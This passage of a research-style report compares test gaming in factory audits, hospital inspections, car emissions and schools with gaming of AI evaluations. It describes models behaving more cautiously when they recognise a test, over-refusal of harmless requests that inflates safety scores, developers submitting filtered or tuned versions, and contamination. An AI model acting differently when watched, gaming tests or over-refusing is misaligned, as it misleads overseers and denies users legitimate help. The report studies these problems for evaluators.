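The size of the reduction is less certain than its direction, because it depends partly on a few very dirty factories under the old terms. Capping the highest 1% of readings lowers the estimate to 0.11. Duflo and colleagues argue that the extreme readings are genuine, because those factories had a record of breaking the limits.

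The experiment tested the changes largely as a bundle, so its results don't separate the effects of random assignment, central payment and rechecks. The sample was too small to test each change separately, and some might achieve little alone. Auditors who earned more but faced no rechecks could keep the extra money without reporting more accurately. If factories still chose their auditors, those known for leniency would still win business, even with rechecks.

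Pay for accuracy began a year after the other changes, which gives some separate evidence of its effect. When it began, the pollution that auditors reported under the new terms rose by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the old terms. This suggests that the bonus made auditors more honest, but it began at the same time for every factory under the new terms, so another change at the start of that year could have caused the rise.

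Most of the gaming this experiment detected was auditors writing down false numbers. Factories could also have gamed the audits, since they knew the dates of the visits and could run their pollution controls harder on those days. The later survey makes it less likely that this was mistaken for a real improvement. But the survey measured the same pollutants as the audits, so it could not show whether factories had neglected other hazards to reduce these pollutants. The experiment is good evidence that better auditing can reduce a measured harm, but it did not test for displacement.

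### More inspections or better-chosen ones

Gujarat's regulator also sent its own inspectors to factories. In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), the same researchers, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, tested whether more visits would help by doubling the inspection rate for a randomly chosen group of factories. Compliance rose only slightly.

The researchers suspected that the extra visits were going to the wrong factories. They built a model of how the regulator chooses its targets and used the experiment to estimate the model's main quantities. When the regulator chose which factories to visit, it inspected half of them less than once a year, while those it expected to be dirtiest could get ten visits. In their simulations, visits chosen by the regulator reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random visits.

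An invented example shows how targeting could make such a difference. Suppose five out of 100 factories pollute badly enough to risk closure. Inspectors who visit 20 factories at random will find one of the five on average. If they instead visit 20 suspects that include three of the five, they will find three. The other visits achieve little, because the regulator seldom punishes moderate violations severely.

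The threefold advantage is less certain than the weak effect of the extra visits, because it comes from a simulation, not a direct comparison of two randomly chosen groups. The experiment also added visits to those the regulator was already making, so it does not show that a regulator could stop inspecting without consequences. How well targeting works depends on the regulator's information. Duflo and colleagues found that the regulator knew little about how much each factory polluted, and that better monitoring would reduce emissions.

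This is compatible with Truong and colleagues' theoretical case for choosing test tasks at random, because the developer in their theory is certain to face a test and unsure only of what it will contain. The factories in Gujarat could already expect inspectors to measure the regulated pollutants, and only the factories that received an extra visit were chosen at random. An AI evaluator could follow both findings by testing most thoroughly the models it has most reason to worry about, while keeping the exact tasks unpredictable.

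### Announced and unannounced visits to Danish hospitals

*Unannounced versus Announced Hospital Surveys* (Ehlers, Simonsen and colleagues, 2017) compared surprise visits with announced ones, which neither experiment in Gujarat did. It studied Danish public hospitals, which at the time received an announced accreditation visit every three years. Doctors had complained that preparing for these visits took time away from patients, which is a complaint about displacement. In response, the accreditation body decided to look into unannounced visits.

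Of the 30 hospitals invited, 23 took part. The researchers randomly assigned 12 to a surprise visit and 11 to an announced one. They gave every hospital a date for a meeting with its managers and let it believe that the surveyors would come two days before that meeting. The surveyors visited the 11 hospitals in the announced group when expected and the other 12 about three months early.

A doctor and a nurse spent two days in each hospital checking departments against 113 indicators covering organisation, patients' path through the hospital and patient safety. They graded most indicators on a four-point scale, and the analysis counted only the top grade as compliance. Ehlers and colleagues had planned the trial assuming that 5% of ratings would be non-compliant in announced visits and 10% in surprise visits.

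The surveyors gave the top grade in 96.5% of ratings on announced visits and 96.0% on surprise visits, from 16,202 ratings in total. The estimated difference was 0.6 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.5 points lower on surprise visits to 1.3 points higher. This is consistent with no difference but rules out the five-point gap. There was also no significant difference on six standards critical to patient safety, such as identifying patients correctly and handling medicines.

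This is good evidence that surprise made little difference in this trial, but weak evidence that the same would be true when a hospital has something to lose. Ehlers and colleagues had agreed that the results would not become public or affect accreditation, so hospitals with an announced date had no formal reason to prepare. In Lazear's terms, there was no penalty, and without one it hardly matters whether a test is secret. The hospitals in the surprise group also expected a visit within months, so some may have started preparing before the surveyors arrived.

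The trial measured what surveyors found, not how long staff spent preparing, so it did not settle the doctors' complaint. Ehlers and colleagues also did not measure patients' health, which the non-randomised American study *Patient Mortality During Unannounced Accreditation Surveys* did. *Evaluating the Impact of Short-Notice Accreditation Assessment on Hospitals' Patient Safety* adds that the trial did not examine how surprise visits affected hospitals' safety culture. Australia ran its own trial in 2017 and then made short-notice assessments compulsory for all its hospitals.

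### What carries over to AI

The conflict of interest in Gujarat applies most directly to AI. Under the White House accord, AI companies are to hire their own external auditors, much as the factories did before the experiment. In Gujarat, the same audit firms reported differently under different terms, which suggests that choosing reputable auditors may not be enough. However, Duflo and colleagues warn that their findings may not apply to other sectors. They note that reputation gives auditors a stronger reason to be honest in markets with only a few firms, but they think recent American history suggests that reputation is not enough without oversight.

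The rechecks are harder to copy in AI evaluation. Two teams can sample the same chimney a few days apart with standard equipment, and if their readings differ widely and consistently, somebody has probably made a mistake or lied. Some checks on AI models take similarly little effort, such as repeating a fixed set of requests and counting how many the model refuses, or checking whether the tested version matches the one on sale.

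But no instrument can measure a model's ability to help build a weapon or break into a network. Evaluators have to draw that ability out with prompts, tools and time, so two honest teams can reach different answers, and failing to find a capability does not prove it is absent. Without a reliable second measurement to check against, it is also unclear how to pay an evaluator for accuracy. A bonus for agreeing with another evaluator could reward both for running the same shallow test.

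Rechecks also require access. The colleges in Gujarat could return to a factory without notice. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) points out that AI developers, by contrast, decide who may examine their models and how. Outsiders who probe a model without permission risk losing access or facing legal threats. Anyone with an account can recheck some of a released model's behaviour, but not that of a model still inside the company.

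Even in Gujarat, where audits were compulsory, about 30% of factories filed no report in a given year. Among those that did file, the fall in emissions was smaller and no longer statistically significant. Duflo and colleagues take this as a sign that the dirtiest factories were avoiding audits under the old terms. An AI developer with something to hide can avoid voluntary testing even more easily. More accurate reports may also change behaviour less in AI, because the factories that cut their emissions were those most at risk of a penalty, and most current AI tests carry none.

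The small number of AI developers is another obstacle. Gujarat's regulator oversaw about 20,000 factories, while only a handful of developers build the most capable AI models. Suppose an experimenter chose three of six developers at random for a test and then ranked all six by safety. There are 20 ways to choose three from six, so even if the test had no effect, the three tested developers would have a 1 in 20 chance of taking the top three places. An experiment that size could detect only a very consistent effect. If even one untested developer ranked above a tested one, the result would be ambiguous.

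An evaluator could get a larger sample by randomising risks instead of developers, for example by choosing at random which of 50 risks to tell a developer it will test. But the test may then affect the comparison group too. Gujarat showed tentative signs of this, as auditors who had recently faced a recheck began to report more accurately for factories under the old terms. The problem would probably be worse inside an AI company, where the same staff work on many risks and training a model to refuse one kind of request can change how it responds to others. If that training also made the model safer on the unannounced risks, the experiment would understate the benefit of the test.

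## Tested and untested behaviour in other industries

When nobody can assign tests at random, researchers can sometimes compare how the same organisation performs when it is being tested and when it isn't. They need a test that happens only at known times or under known conditions, and a record of how the organisation performs the rest of the time. If a factory is cleaner on inspection days than on other days, its managers may be gaming the inspections.

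In *Unwatched Pollution*, Zou (2021) describes two obstacles to comparing tested and untested behaviour. Independent measurements from outside the test are usually missing. Inspectors also tend to visit when they suspect a problem, such as a leak, so the days they choose differ from other days for reasons unrelated to the visit.

Even with good records, a gap between tested and untested behaviour can arise without gaming. A laboratory test of a car leaves out traffic jams and cold mornings, so fuel use on the road would differ from the laboratory figure even if every carmaker were honest. Researchers therefore check whether the gap grows when more depends on the test and disappears when nothing does. The gap also doesn't measure the test's overall effect, because a company may improve everywhere but improve more where it is tested.

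### Preparing for the conditions of the test

In 2007 the European Union announced a limit on the average carbon emissions of each manufacturer's new cars, and it began enforcing the limit in 2012. Several countries also tied car taxes to emissions. The official emissions figures came from a laboratory test in which a driver drove the car on rollers through a fixed series of speeds. Independent facilities ran the test, but the carmakers funded them.

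Reynaert and Sallee (2021), in *Who Benefits When Firms Game Corrective Policies?*, documented a steep rise in gaming after these policies began. Their data came from a Dutch fuel-card company, which recorded the litres drivers bought and the mileage they typed in at the pump. After removing unreliable entries, Reynaert and Sallee had data on 24 million purchases by 266,000 drivers.

Cars released around 1998 used about 12% more fuel on the road than their official rating, and 2014 models used almost 55% more. Official consumption fell from 6.2 litres per 100 km for 2006 models to under 4 for 2014 models, while road consumption fell only from about 6.5 for 2008 models to 5.9. Reynaert and Sallee estimate that about 65% of the official improvement since the policies began was false.

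Drivers' habits probably don't explain the change. The data include cars of different ages on the road in the same month, so Reynaert and Sallee could separate the effect of a car's release year from the effects of traffic, weather and fuel prices. Allowing for cars possibly using more fuel as they age reduced the estimated rise from 41 percentage points to 34. If lower fuel costs made people drive less carefully, the gap should have grown faster for diesel cars, which are more efficient, but it did not.

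The comparison has weaknesses. Most of the drivers had company cars and did not pay for their own fuel, which affects the size of the gap in any one year more than its change over time. The EU's rule also applied to all carmakers at once, so there was no unregulated group. The gap rose for every manufacturer that Reynaert and Sallee examined.

Much of this was narrow preparation. The rules did not expressly forbid carmakers from modifying the cars they sent for testing. Reynaert and Sallee cite reports that carmakers taped over seams in the bodywork, removed side mirrors and over-inflated the tyres. Carmakers could also tune an engine to the exact speeds in the test. The remedy for this kind of gaming is to specify the condition of the test car and make the test more like ordinary driving.

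Buyers may have had little reason to complain about the gaming. In Reynaert and Sallee's simulations, it saved carmakers the cost of real compliance. They passed on enough of that saving in lower prices to leave buyers better off, even those who believed the false ratings, but the public still bore the extra emissions.

In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) announced that Volkswagen had fitted diesel cars with a "defeat device", software that recognised the laboratory test and ran the emission controls fully only during the test. On the road, the cars emitted far more nitrogen oxides than the law allowed. This was deliberate cheating, and a more realistic laboratory test might only have led Volkswagen to rewrite the software. Deterring such cheating takes both penalties and checks under conditions the company cannot recognise.

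Schools can also prepare pupils narrowly for a particular test. In *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement* (1991), Koretz, Linn and colleagues studied a large, poor urban US school district that had replaced its standard test after 1986. The district published each school's results, and staff felt under pressure to raise them. Both tests were ordinary multiple-choice papers. In 1990 the researchers gave the old test to 840 third-grade pupils (ages eight to nine) at 36 schools.

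The table shows the median school's mathematics score in grade levels. A score of 3.7 is the national average for the spring of third grade, and 0.1 is about a month of schooling.

| Year | Test | Median school's score |
|---|---|---|
| 1986 | Old test, in official use | 4.25 |
| 1987 | New test, first year | 3.7 |
| 1990 | New test | 4.3 |
| 1990 | Old test, given again by the researchers | 3.83 |

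The official results showed only a dip and a recovery, but on the old test, pupils were about four months behind those of 1986. Reading scores on the old test fell by a similar amount, but they had barely risen on the new test, so that fall may partly reflect a real decline.

Pupils trying less hard on a test that didn't count is an unlikely explanation for the lower scores. Koretz and colleagues gave about 135 pupils a second version of the new test, with different questions and no consequences, a few weeks after the official one. Scores on the two versions differed by no more than a month of schooling. This also suggests that teachers had prepared pupils for a type of test and not just for particular questions, because the preparation carried over to new questions of the same type.

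These were preliminary results from one district, which the researchers had promised not to identify. *Source of Lake Wobegon*, a critique of this line of research, objects that both the district and the tests are unidentified, which makes the result hard for others to check.

Chicago put 71 elementary schools on probation in the 1996–97 school year, which made staff fear for their jobs, according to Education Next's *High Stakes in Chicago*. Scores rose substantially, but a changing population of pupils could have contributed. In *Accountability, Incentives and Behavior*, the economist Brian Jacob (2005) used individual pupils' records and a comparison with other Midwestern cities, and attributed sharp gains in reading and mathematics to the policy. Younger pupils made no such gains on a low-stakes state exam. Jacob also found that teachers moved away from science and social studies, which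 counted for less, a form of displacement that Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory predicts.

Teachers in Kentucky gave a similar account of their state's test. They credited early gains much more to test preparation and familiarity than to better knowledge or skills, according to *Perceived Effects of the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS)*, a survey by Koretz, Barron and colleagues (1996). To fix this problem, the examiner would have to vary the format and the parts of the subject that the test covers, as well as the questions.

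### Extra effort while somebody is measuring

The EPA requires American counties to keep particles in the air below national limits. Measuring them is expensive, so the EPA allows many monitoring sites to operate only one day in six, and it publishes the calendar before the year begins. If a county breaks the limits, its factories face stricter permits and it can lose federal highway money.

Zou used satellite readings to compare pollution on monitored and unmonitored days around 1,193 of these sites from 2001 to 2013. The air contained 1.6% more particles on unmonitored days, about the usual difference between weekdays and weekends. Pollution was steady across the five unmonitored days and dipped on the sixth.

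Few other influences on air quality follow a strict six-day cycle, and Zou's further checks also suggest that the monitoring caused the gap. There was no gap around sites that measured pollution every day, or around more than 800 sites that mostly followed the six-day calendar but measured pollutants with no legal limit. Where a site closed, the gap disappeared because pollution rose on what would have been monitoring days. This suggests that polluters had been cutting back on those days without polluting more on the others.

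The response was stronger than average when a county was close to breaking the limits. The gap exceeded 7% when the previous month's average for fine particles was above the annual limit of 15 micrograms per cubic metre, and it was close to zero after clean months. If a 7% gap lasted all year and applied equally to ground-level readings, a county with an official annual average of 15 would have a true average of about 15.9.

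Zou could not observe which factories cut back, but local governments seem to have played a part. They were about 10% more likely to issue a public air quality warning on monitored days. These warnings ask residents to drive less and save energy, so the air may really have been cleaner on those days. The evidence therefore points to a temporary rise in effort rather than false readings.

The obvious remedy is to measure more often. The gap was below 0.3% around sites that operated every third day, and could have been due to chance. But the EPA assigns more frequent monitoring to more polluted areas, so the smaller gap may not be due to monitoring frequency alone. Zou also found signs of gaming at some of the third-day sites. Monitoring every day would remove the opportunity for gaming, but by the EPA's 1993 figures it costs about $41,000 a year per site, compared with $21,000 for one day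 in six.

Hospital inspections also appear to produce a temporary rise in effort. *Patient Mortality During Unannounced Accreditation Surveys at US Hospitals* (Barnett, Olenski and Jena, 2017) examined surprise visits by the Joint Commission, a body that accredits American hospitals. The study compared patients admitted during the week of a visit with those admitted in the three weeks before and after. All were on Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older people, and the data covered 1,984 hospitals from 2008 to 2012.

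Of the patients admitted during visits, 7.03% died within 30 days, compared with 7.21% of those admitted in the surrounding weeks. After adjustment for differences between patients, the gap was 0.12 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.22), or roughly 290 fewer deaths among the 244,787 patients admitted during visits. The adjusted gap was larger at major teaching hospitals, at 0.38 points, but that estimate was less precise.

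Chance is unlikely to explain the fall in mortality during visits. Barnett and colleagues shuffled the visit dates at random 1,000 times, and the fall was larger for the real dates than for 99.5% of the shuffled ones. Hospitals did not admit noticeably fewer patients during visits, and the patients were similar to those admitted at other times. But there was no significant change in *Clostridium difficile* infections or in the other safety measures, so it is unclear why fewer patients died. In Harvard Medical School's *Under Scrutiny*, Jena suggests that staff concentrate harder when observed, and the researchers say that finding the exact cause will take more work.

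The hospitals delivered a real benefit during the test, which a taped-over car does not. Inspectors came to check whether staff followed good practice, and patients' survival improved as well. But the improvement ended when the inspectors left, and they probably saw better care than patients ordinarily get. Punishing the hospitals would make little sense. It would be better to find out what staff did differently and help them keep doing it.

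This result is compatible with the Danish randomised trial, which compared announced with surprise visits and not weeks with and without inspectors.

### Where checks came with lasting improvement

Studies that compare tested and untested behaviour are likely to make outside checks look bad, because researchers tend to choose places where they expect gaming. Other studies track results over a longer period, and many find that they improved.

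*The impact of hospital accreditation on the quality of healthcare*, a systematic review, found 24 studies of patients' clinical outcomes. Fifteen reported a positive effect, five found no effect, and none concluded that accreditation did harm overall. The studies that linked accreditation to lower mortality covered only two schemes, one American and one Danish. Some of them compared more compliant hospitals with less compliant ones, but well-run hospitals may both comply better and have lower mortality.

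A South Korean study, *Association between Accreditation and In-Hospital Mortality in Patients with Major Cardiovascular Diseases*, avoids that problem by following the same hospitals over time. After the hospitals were accredited, fewer of their heart attack and stroke patients died within 30 days, although staffing and the mix of patients had not changed significantly. But treatment may have improved over those years for other reasons.

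Evidence from China suggests that monitoring can improve air quality if it runs continuously and leads to enforcement. *Informed Enforcement* studied the introduction of real-time air monitors. To separate the monitors' effect from other changes, it used the central government's criteria for assigning them. Local officials took more action against polluting firms and chose their targets better, and total pollution fell.

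Continuous measurement can still be gamed. *Strategic Capture of Monitors* examined Chinese cities that signed contracts with the firms assigned to operate their monitoring stations. Air pollution dropped around the time of signing, which suggests the cities may have been buying favourable readings. Gujarat's factories had similar influence over the auditors they paid.

Kentucky's later school results were more encouraging than its teachers' early accounts. Its fourth-graders improved on a low-stakes national reading test between 1994 and 1998. The state had left some pupils with disabilities out of the 1998 test, which could have inflated the result. Hoff (1999), in *Ky.'s 1998 NAEP Gains Declared Statistically Significant*, reported that a second analysis estimated how the excluded pupils would have done and found the gain as large as first thought. This shows that pupils under a high-stakes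 testing system can improve on a test their teachers have less reason to prepare them for, though it does not prove that the state's own high-stakes test caused the gain.

### The same comparison for AI models

Researchers could compare how an AI model behaves in an outside test with how the same version behaves in ordinary use. For example, Tarn's model fulfilled 5% of the institute's requests for help with cyberattacks, and researchers could compare that with the share of such requests it fulfils for customers. For a test of dangerous capability, they would compare what evaluators got the model to do with what its most skilled users get it to do.

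The raw gap could mislead, as a single year's fuel figures could. Real attackers may split a request into harmless-looking parts, which makes it harder to refuse than a typical test question. A more informative check would be whether the gap widens when a test begins to affect sales or regulation, and whether it is wider for the risks the test covers than for similar risks it leaves out. Small gaps would be hard to detect because with only 200 requests, for example, a score of 5% is compatible with a true rate of about 2% to 9%.

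A large gap would still need an explanation. If Tarn put a filter only on the copy it sent to the institute, its conduct would resemble Volkswagen's. If Tarn gave customers the same model, but the model refused only requests worded like the test, its conduct would be more like the schools'. A temporary rise in effort is more likely among a developer's staff than in the model. For example, more people might watch for misuse while evaluators are at work. Evaluation awareness could also produce a gap, even if nobody wrote software like Volkswagen's.

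An evaluator that repeats its test through an ordinary customer account would expose the filter but might miss the narrow training, because the requests would still be in the evaluator's style. The work of Koretz and colleagues suggests that even new questions may not help if they closely resemble the old ones.

The full comparison requires records of real use, and the developer usually holds most of them. It also knows which version of the model and which filters each customer had at the time. The conversations are private, and somebody has to decide which were attempted attacks. If the developer uses its own detection software to sort them, the software may miss the same requests that got past the safeguards, which would make the gap look smaller than it is.

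AI has no equivalent of Zou's satellite, which could observe every county without anyone's permission. The Dutch fuel-card company is a more promising precedent, because it was neither a carmaker nor a regulator and had collected the data for its own business. Companies that build AI models into their products may likewise keep logs of what the models do. But each company sees only its own users' activity, and may have to keep it confidential. When a developer publishes a model's weights, even the developer cannot see most uses of the model.

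## AI models' scores on known tests compared with new ones

Even without records of real use, researchers can compare a model's score on a test its developer knew with its score on new questions. They can also compare the version a developer submitted for a test with the version it released. Most of these comparisons concern how capable or popular a model is, because developers have advertised such scores for years, and fewer concern safety.

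### Choosing which version to rank

Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, is a ranking that buyers read. A visitor types a request, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The operator, then called LMArena, turns the votes into scores. A model that scores 100 points higher than another should win about 64% of their contests. The votes measure what visitors like, not how safe a model is, but developers can game a popularity ranking in many of the ways they can game a safety test.

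Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, studied 2 million of these contests, involving 243 models. They found that LMArena let some developers privately test several unreleased versions of a model and publish only the score of the version they chose. They counted 27 private versions from Meta between January and March 2025, shortly before it released its Llama 4 models, and ten from Google. They found none from academic laboratories.

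The best of several scores is partly luck, because it depends on which visitors happened to vote. The researchers, most of whom worked at Cohere, a smaller AI developer, submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model to see how much luck mattered. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and the ranking was so crowded that four other developers' models could fit between two such scores. Two different versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between.

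LMArena objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the identical copies' margins of error overlapped, so their scores did not really differ. That is correct, but a developer that can publish the luckier score benefits from this kind of error. The margins were about 20 points either way, so the best of 27 identical copies would score about 20 points too high on average. Four times as many votes would halve the error.

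The size of the advantage in practice is disputed. Singh, Nan and colleagues simulated it, but they put the gain at about 100 points from ten versions in one passage and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. LMArena replied that the simulated figures depended on an arbitrary assumption about how much the versions varied. It estimated the gain at about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, falling to zero as new votes came in. An 11-point lead is small, equivalent to an expected win rate of less than 52% against the lower-scoring model.

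LMArena also argued that any larger gain must come from a better model, but this is true only if "better" means more popular with Arena's visitors. A developer that picks the version with the most appealing style will keep that advantage no matter how many new votes arrive, even if the version is no more useful to a hospital or a bank.

Developers can also train on the requests that visitors type into Arena. Singh and colleagues found that 7.3% of the requests from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January 2025, so a developer with one month's requests already has some of the next month's test. They trained three copies of one small model on the same number of examples, varying only the share that came from Arena. Another AI model then judged each copy's answers to 500 Arena-style requests against those of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers also tested the copies on MMLU, a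 multiple-choice exam in many subjects.

| Training examples from Arena | Contests won on Arena-style requests | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

This experiment shows that training on a test's typical requests can more than double the win rate on similar requests without improving an exam score. The gain may still be genuine, because practice on real people's requests could make a model more helpful to them in ways that a multiple-choice exam doesn't measure. LMArena pointed out that no human voted in the experiment, so it does not show that a model's Arena score would rise by the same amount.

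The operator has since changed some of its rules. By mid-2025, LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy* explicitly allowed every developer to test multiple versions. The rules of April 2026, in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, still let developers do this and withdraw unreleased models. If a developer releases a model it tested in private, Arena marks the score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. This removes most of the benefit of luck, but developers can still choose the version that suits Arena's visitors best.

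The 2026 rules also cover a problem that arose with Llama 4. *Llama's Mixture of Vision-Language Experts* reports that an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick reached second place in April 2025, but that this version was tuned for conversation and Meta had released a different one. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) quoted LMArena's statement that Meta "should have made it clearer" that it had customised the model to appeal to human voters. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reported that the released version ranked 32nd a few days later, but cautioned that score differences between models were often marginal.

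Meta had one version tested and released another, as Tarn did when it sent the institute a filtered copy. Arena now requires a developer that wants an early ranking to confirm in writing that the tested model is the one it will release. If the two turn out to differ, Arena removes the model until it can retest it.

### Leaked questions and practised tasks

A developer can submit the same model that it sells and still get a misleading score. One cause is contamination, which means that the model saw test questions or their answers during training. New questions should expose this, because a model that has only memorised an answer cannot solve a similar problem.

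Developers can also train a model for the test task without any leaked questions. If they know a test consists of school mathematics, they can train the model on thousands of other school mathematics problems. The model may learn a real skill, but its score can no longer be compared fairly with that of a model that never practised. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) gave older and newer models the same practice before testing them. The newer models had done better than older ones trained with similar computing power, but most of that advantage disappeared once all of them had practised.

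*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) describes GSM1k, a well-known early check for contamination. The researchers commissioned about 1,000 new word problems to match GSM8K, a public set that developers had used for years. The new problems resembled the old ones in solution length and in how often people solved them, so a drop in a model's score was unlikely to mean the new set was harder.

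Accuracy fell by up to 8 percentage points on the new problems. Some families of models did worse at almost every size. Models that could more easily reproduce the old problems tended to lose more accuracy, which suggests partial memorisation. But the leading models of the time showed little sign of memorisation, and even the worst affected models could solve many problems they had never seen, though their old scores overstated their ability.

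Older machine-learning research also suggests that a test does not necessarily become unreliable once it is familiar. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) rebuilt a famous image-recognition test by following the original method. Models' accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on the new images, but the models kept roughly the same order, and an improvement on the old test went with a larger one on the new test. If ten years of competition had fitted models to the old images, the most successful recent models should have lost the most accuracy. The researchers concluded that scores fell because the new images were slightly harder.

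*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2019), by Roelofs, Shankar and colleagues, examined more than 100 public contests on the website Kaggle. Contestants could submit repeatedly and see their score on one part of the test data, while another part stayed hidden until the end. The paper found little evidence of substantial overfitting, which here means tuning a system to the visible part in ways that fail on the hidden part.

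These results show that learning only your score, even many times, undermines a test less than one might expect. They are less reassuring about language models because a model's training text may contain both the questions and the answers, whereas Kaggle's contestants could not see the answers.

### Faulty questions in coding tests

A test can also give misleading scores because some of its questions are wrong. In SWE-bench Verified, for years a standard measure of programming ability, a model must repair faults taken from real software projects, and small programs check whether the repairs work. OpenAI created the set in 2024 by having three experts review each of 1,699 problems from an older version and keeping 500.

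In February 2026 OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 coding problems. *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* describes an audit of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently. At least 59.4% of them, about 82 problems or 16% of the whole set, had checks that rejected correct repairs. The share of faulty problems among the other 362 is probably lower, because OpenAI audited the ones that models tended to fail. OpenAI also found signs that leading models had seen some of the problems in training.

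Faulty checks lower a model's score and contamination raises it, and the two interact because contamination can help a model pass a faulty check. If a check accepts a repair only when it uses a particular name that the task never mentions, a capable model that has not seen the problem will usually fail, while a model that has memorised the original repair will pass. If no model could pass those 82 problems without knowing the expected answer, a model without that knowledge could score at most about 84%. A developer that pushed its score higher would mostly be improving the model's memory of the test.

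OpenAI had encouraged others to move to SWE-bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks. Leading models' success rate on its 731 public tasks then rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, according to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise coding evaluations* (July 2026). OpenAI audited this test too, checking models' attempts and failure records for signs of faulty tasks.

An audit of this kind can identify tasks that should be removed, but it can't show how much of a 57-point rise came from better programming, leaked answers or practice on similar tasks. Models did become much better at programming over the same period. To separate the causes, an evaluator would need equally difficult tasks from software that no developer could have trained on. The evaluator would also have to check those tasks for faults, which could lower the new scores and make the old ones look inflated.

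OpenAI competes on these tests, so it has some interest in which ones the industry keeps. But faulty tests are common. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* described a review of 445 AI tests, which found that the papers behind them often contained undefined central concepts and claims that went beyond the evidence. Computing's *Experts uncover flaws in hundreds of AI safety and performance tests* noted that the review covered only public tests, so companies' private ones may have similar problems.

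### Safety scores that reward refusal

Undefined concepts are a particular problem for safety tests because a score can rise for reasons that have little to do with safety. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) compared models' results on many safety tests with their general ability. Many safety scores rose closely in line with general ability and with the computing power used in training. A developer could therefore build a more capable model in the ordinary way and advertise its higher scores as progress on safety, a practice the paper calls "safetywashing".

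More recent studies have looked inside the safety tests to see what they measure. They use item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates how difficult each question is and how well it separates strong candidates from weak ones. In its common form, the probability that a model gives the answer the test rewards is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))).

Here θ (theta) is the model's general tendency to give such answers, b is the difficulty of the question, and a is how sharply the question separates models with different values of θ. When θ equals b, the probability is one half.

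*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) applies this theory to 192 models and eight safety tests. The four researchers, two of whom work at the UK's AI Security Institute, found that no single tendency accounted for the results. Three tendencies together explained 77% of the variation between models: how strictly a model refuses, how truthful it is, and how it handles requests whose harm depends on context.

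Strict models score well on some tests and badly on another because they refuse more requests. Models that did well on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, also tended to do well on a similar set called SORRY-Bench (the correlation was 0.89, where 1 is a perfect match). But those models tended to do badly on OR-Bench-Hard, which contains harmless requests that look dangerous (the correlations were between −0.67 and −0.77). A buyer who saw only the first two scores would not notice this over-refusal, the refusing of harmless requests.

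Averaging all eight tests would not solve the problem. Five of them mainly test whether a model refuses harmful requests, and only one is dedicated to over-refusal. Suppose Tarn makes its model stricter, and its score rises by 10 points on each of the five but falls by 30 points on OR-Bench-Hard. The average still rises by 2.5 points, although the model now refuses 30 more of every 100 harmless requests in that test. As Fonseca Rivera and colleagues point out, any combined score involves a choice about how much each kind of mistake matters.

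The correlations come from comparing different models, not from retraining one model to be stricter and measuring the result. They also don't show that any developer chose over-refusal to improve its score. A company may instead prefer a strict model because it fears bad publicity or lawsuits. But a developer that wanted to improve quickly on a test of harmful requests would find it easier to make its model over-refuse than to teach it to tell dangerous requests from harmless ones.

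Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026), in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, analysed HarmBench results for 81 models from HELM Safety, a public collection of safety tests. They found that a model's overall tendency to refuse was a poor predictor of which requests it would refuse. Predictions improved when they allowed for separate tendencies on direct requests, requests set in a longer scenario, and requests to reproduce copyrighted text.

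Copyright requests make up 100 of the 398 requests analysed. If a model failed all 100, its developer could add 25 points to its score by blocking copyrighted text, without making the model any less helpful to someone planning a chemical attack. The test covers several kinds of harm but combines them into a single score, so an easy improvement on one can look like improvement on the rest.

HELM Safety includes three other sets of harmful requests, on which models had an average pass rate of between 92% and 94%. Amin Karbasi, chief AI scientist at Cisco, told Axios (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*) that when everyone scores 95%, companies may be training on the test. They may also have made their models safer, or the requests may be too easy for current models. When nearly every model passes, it is impossible to tell from the scores which explanation is right, and a new set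 of harder requests would be more informative.

Refusals can also limit what an evaluator learns about how a model would behave if it accepted a task. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four leading models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants inside an AI company. They confirmed no sabotage, but two of the models, both from Anthropic, often refused to take part.

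### When models recognise the test

Evaluation awareness can also make scores on new questions misleading. Test requests often contain invented company names, tidy scenarios or unusually obvious temptations, and a model trained on a lot of text about AI testing may associate these features with being tested. Further training can strengthen this association if the developer corrects bad behaviour mostly in artificial scenarios.

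Suppose Tarn's model recognises 100 of the institute's 200 attack requests as a test and refuses them all, then fulfils 10% of the rest. Its published score is 5%, but it fulfils 10% of attack requests from customers, because none of those look like a test. Tarn may not know this, and its own tests will produce the same misleadingly low score if they look as artificial as the institute's.

To see how much caution under test could change a score, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues told models that they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible. When the instruction applied to every request, θ typically rose by 1.69. For a question with a = 1 that a model would otherwise refuse half the time, this increase would raise the refusal rate to about 84% without the developer changing the model itself.

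The researchers then tried to detect this caution from the answers alone. A model that is cautious only on some requests produces odd patterns, such as passing difficult questions while failing easy ones. Looking for such patterns flagged at least 90% of these cases, but only 35% of those in which the model was cautious throughout. Comparing the model's results with its own earlier ones caught most of the cases that were missed.

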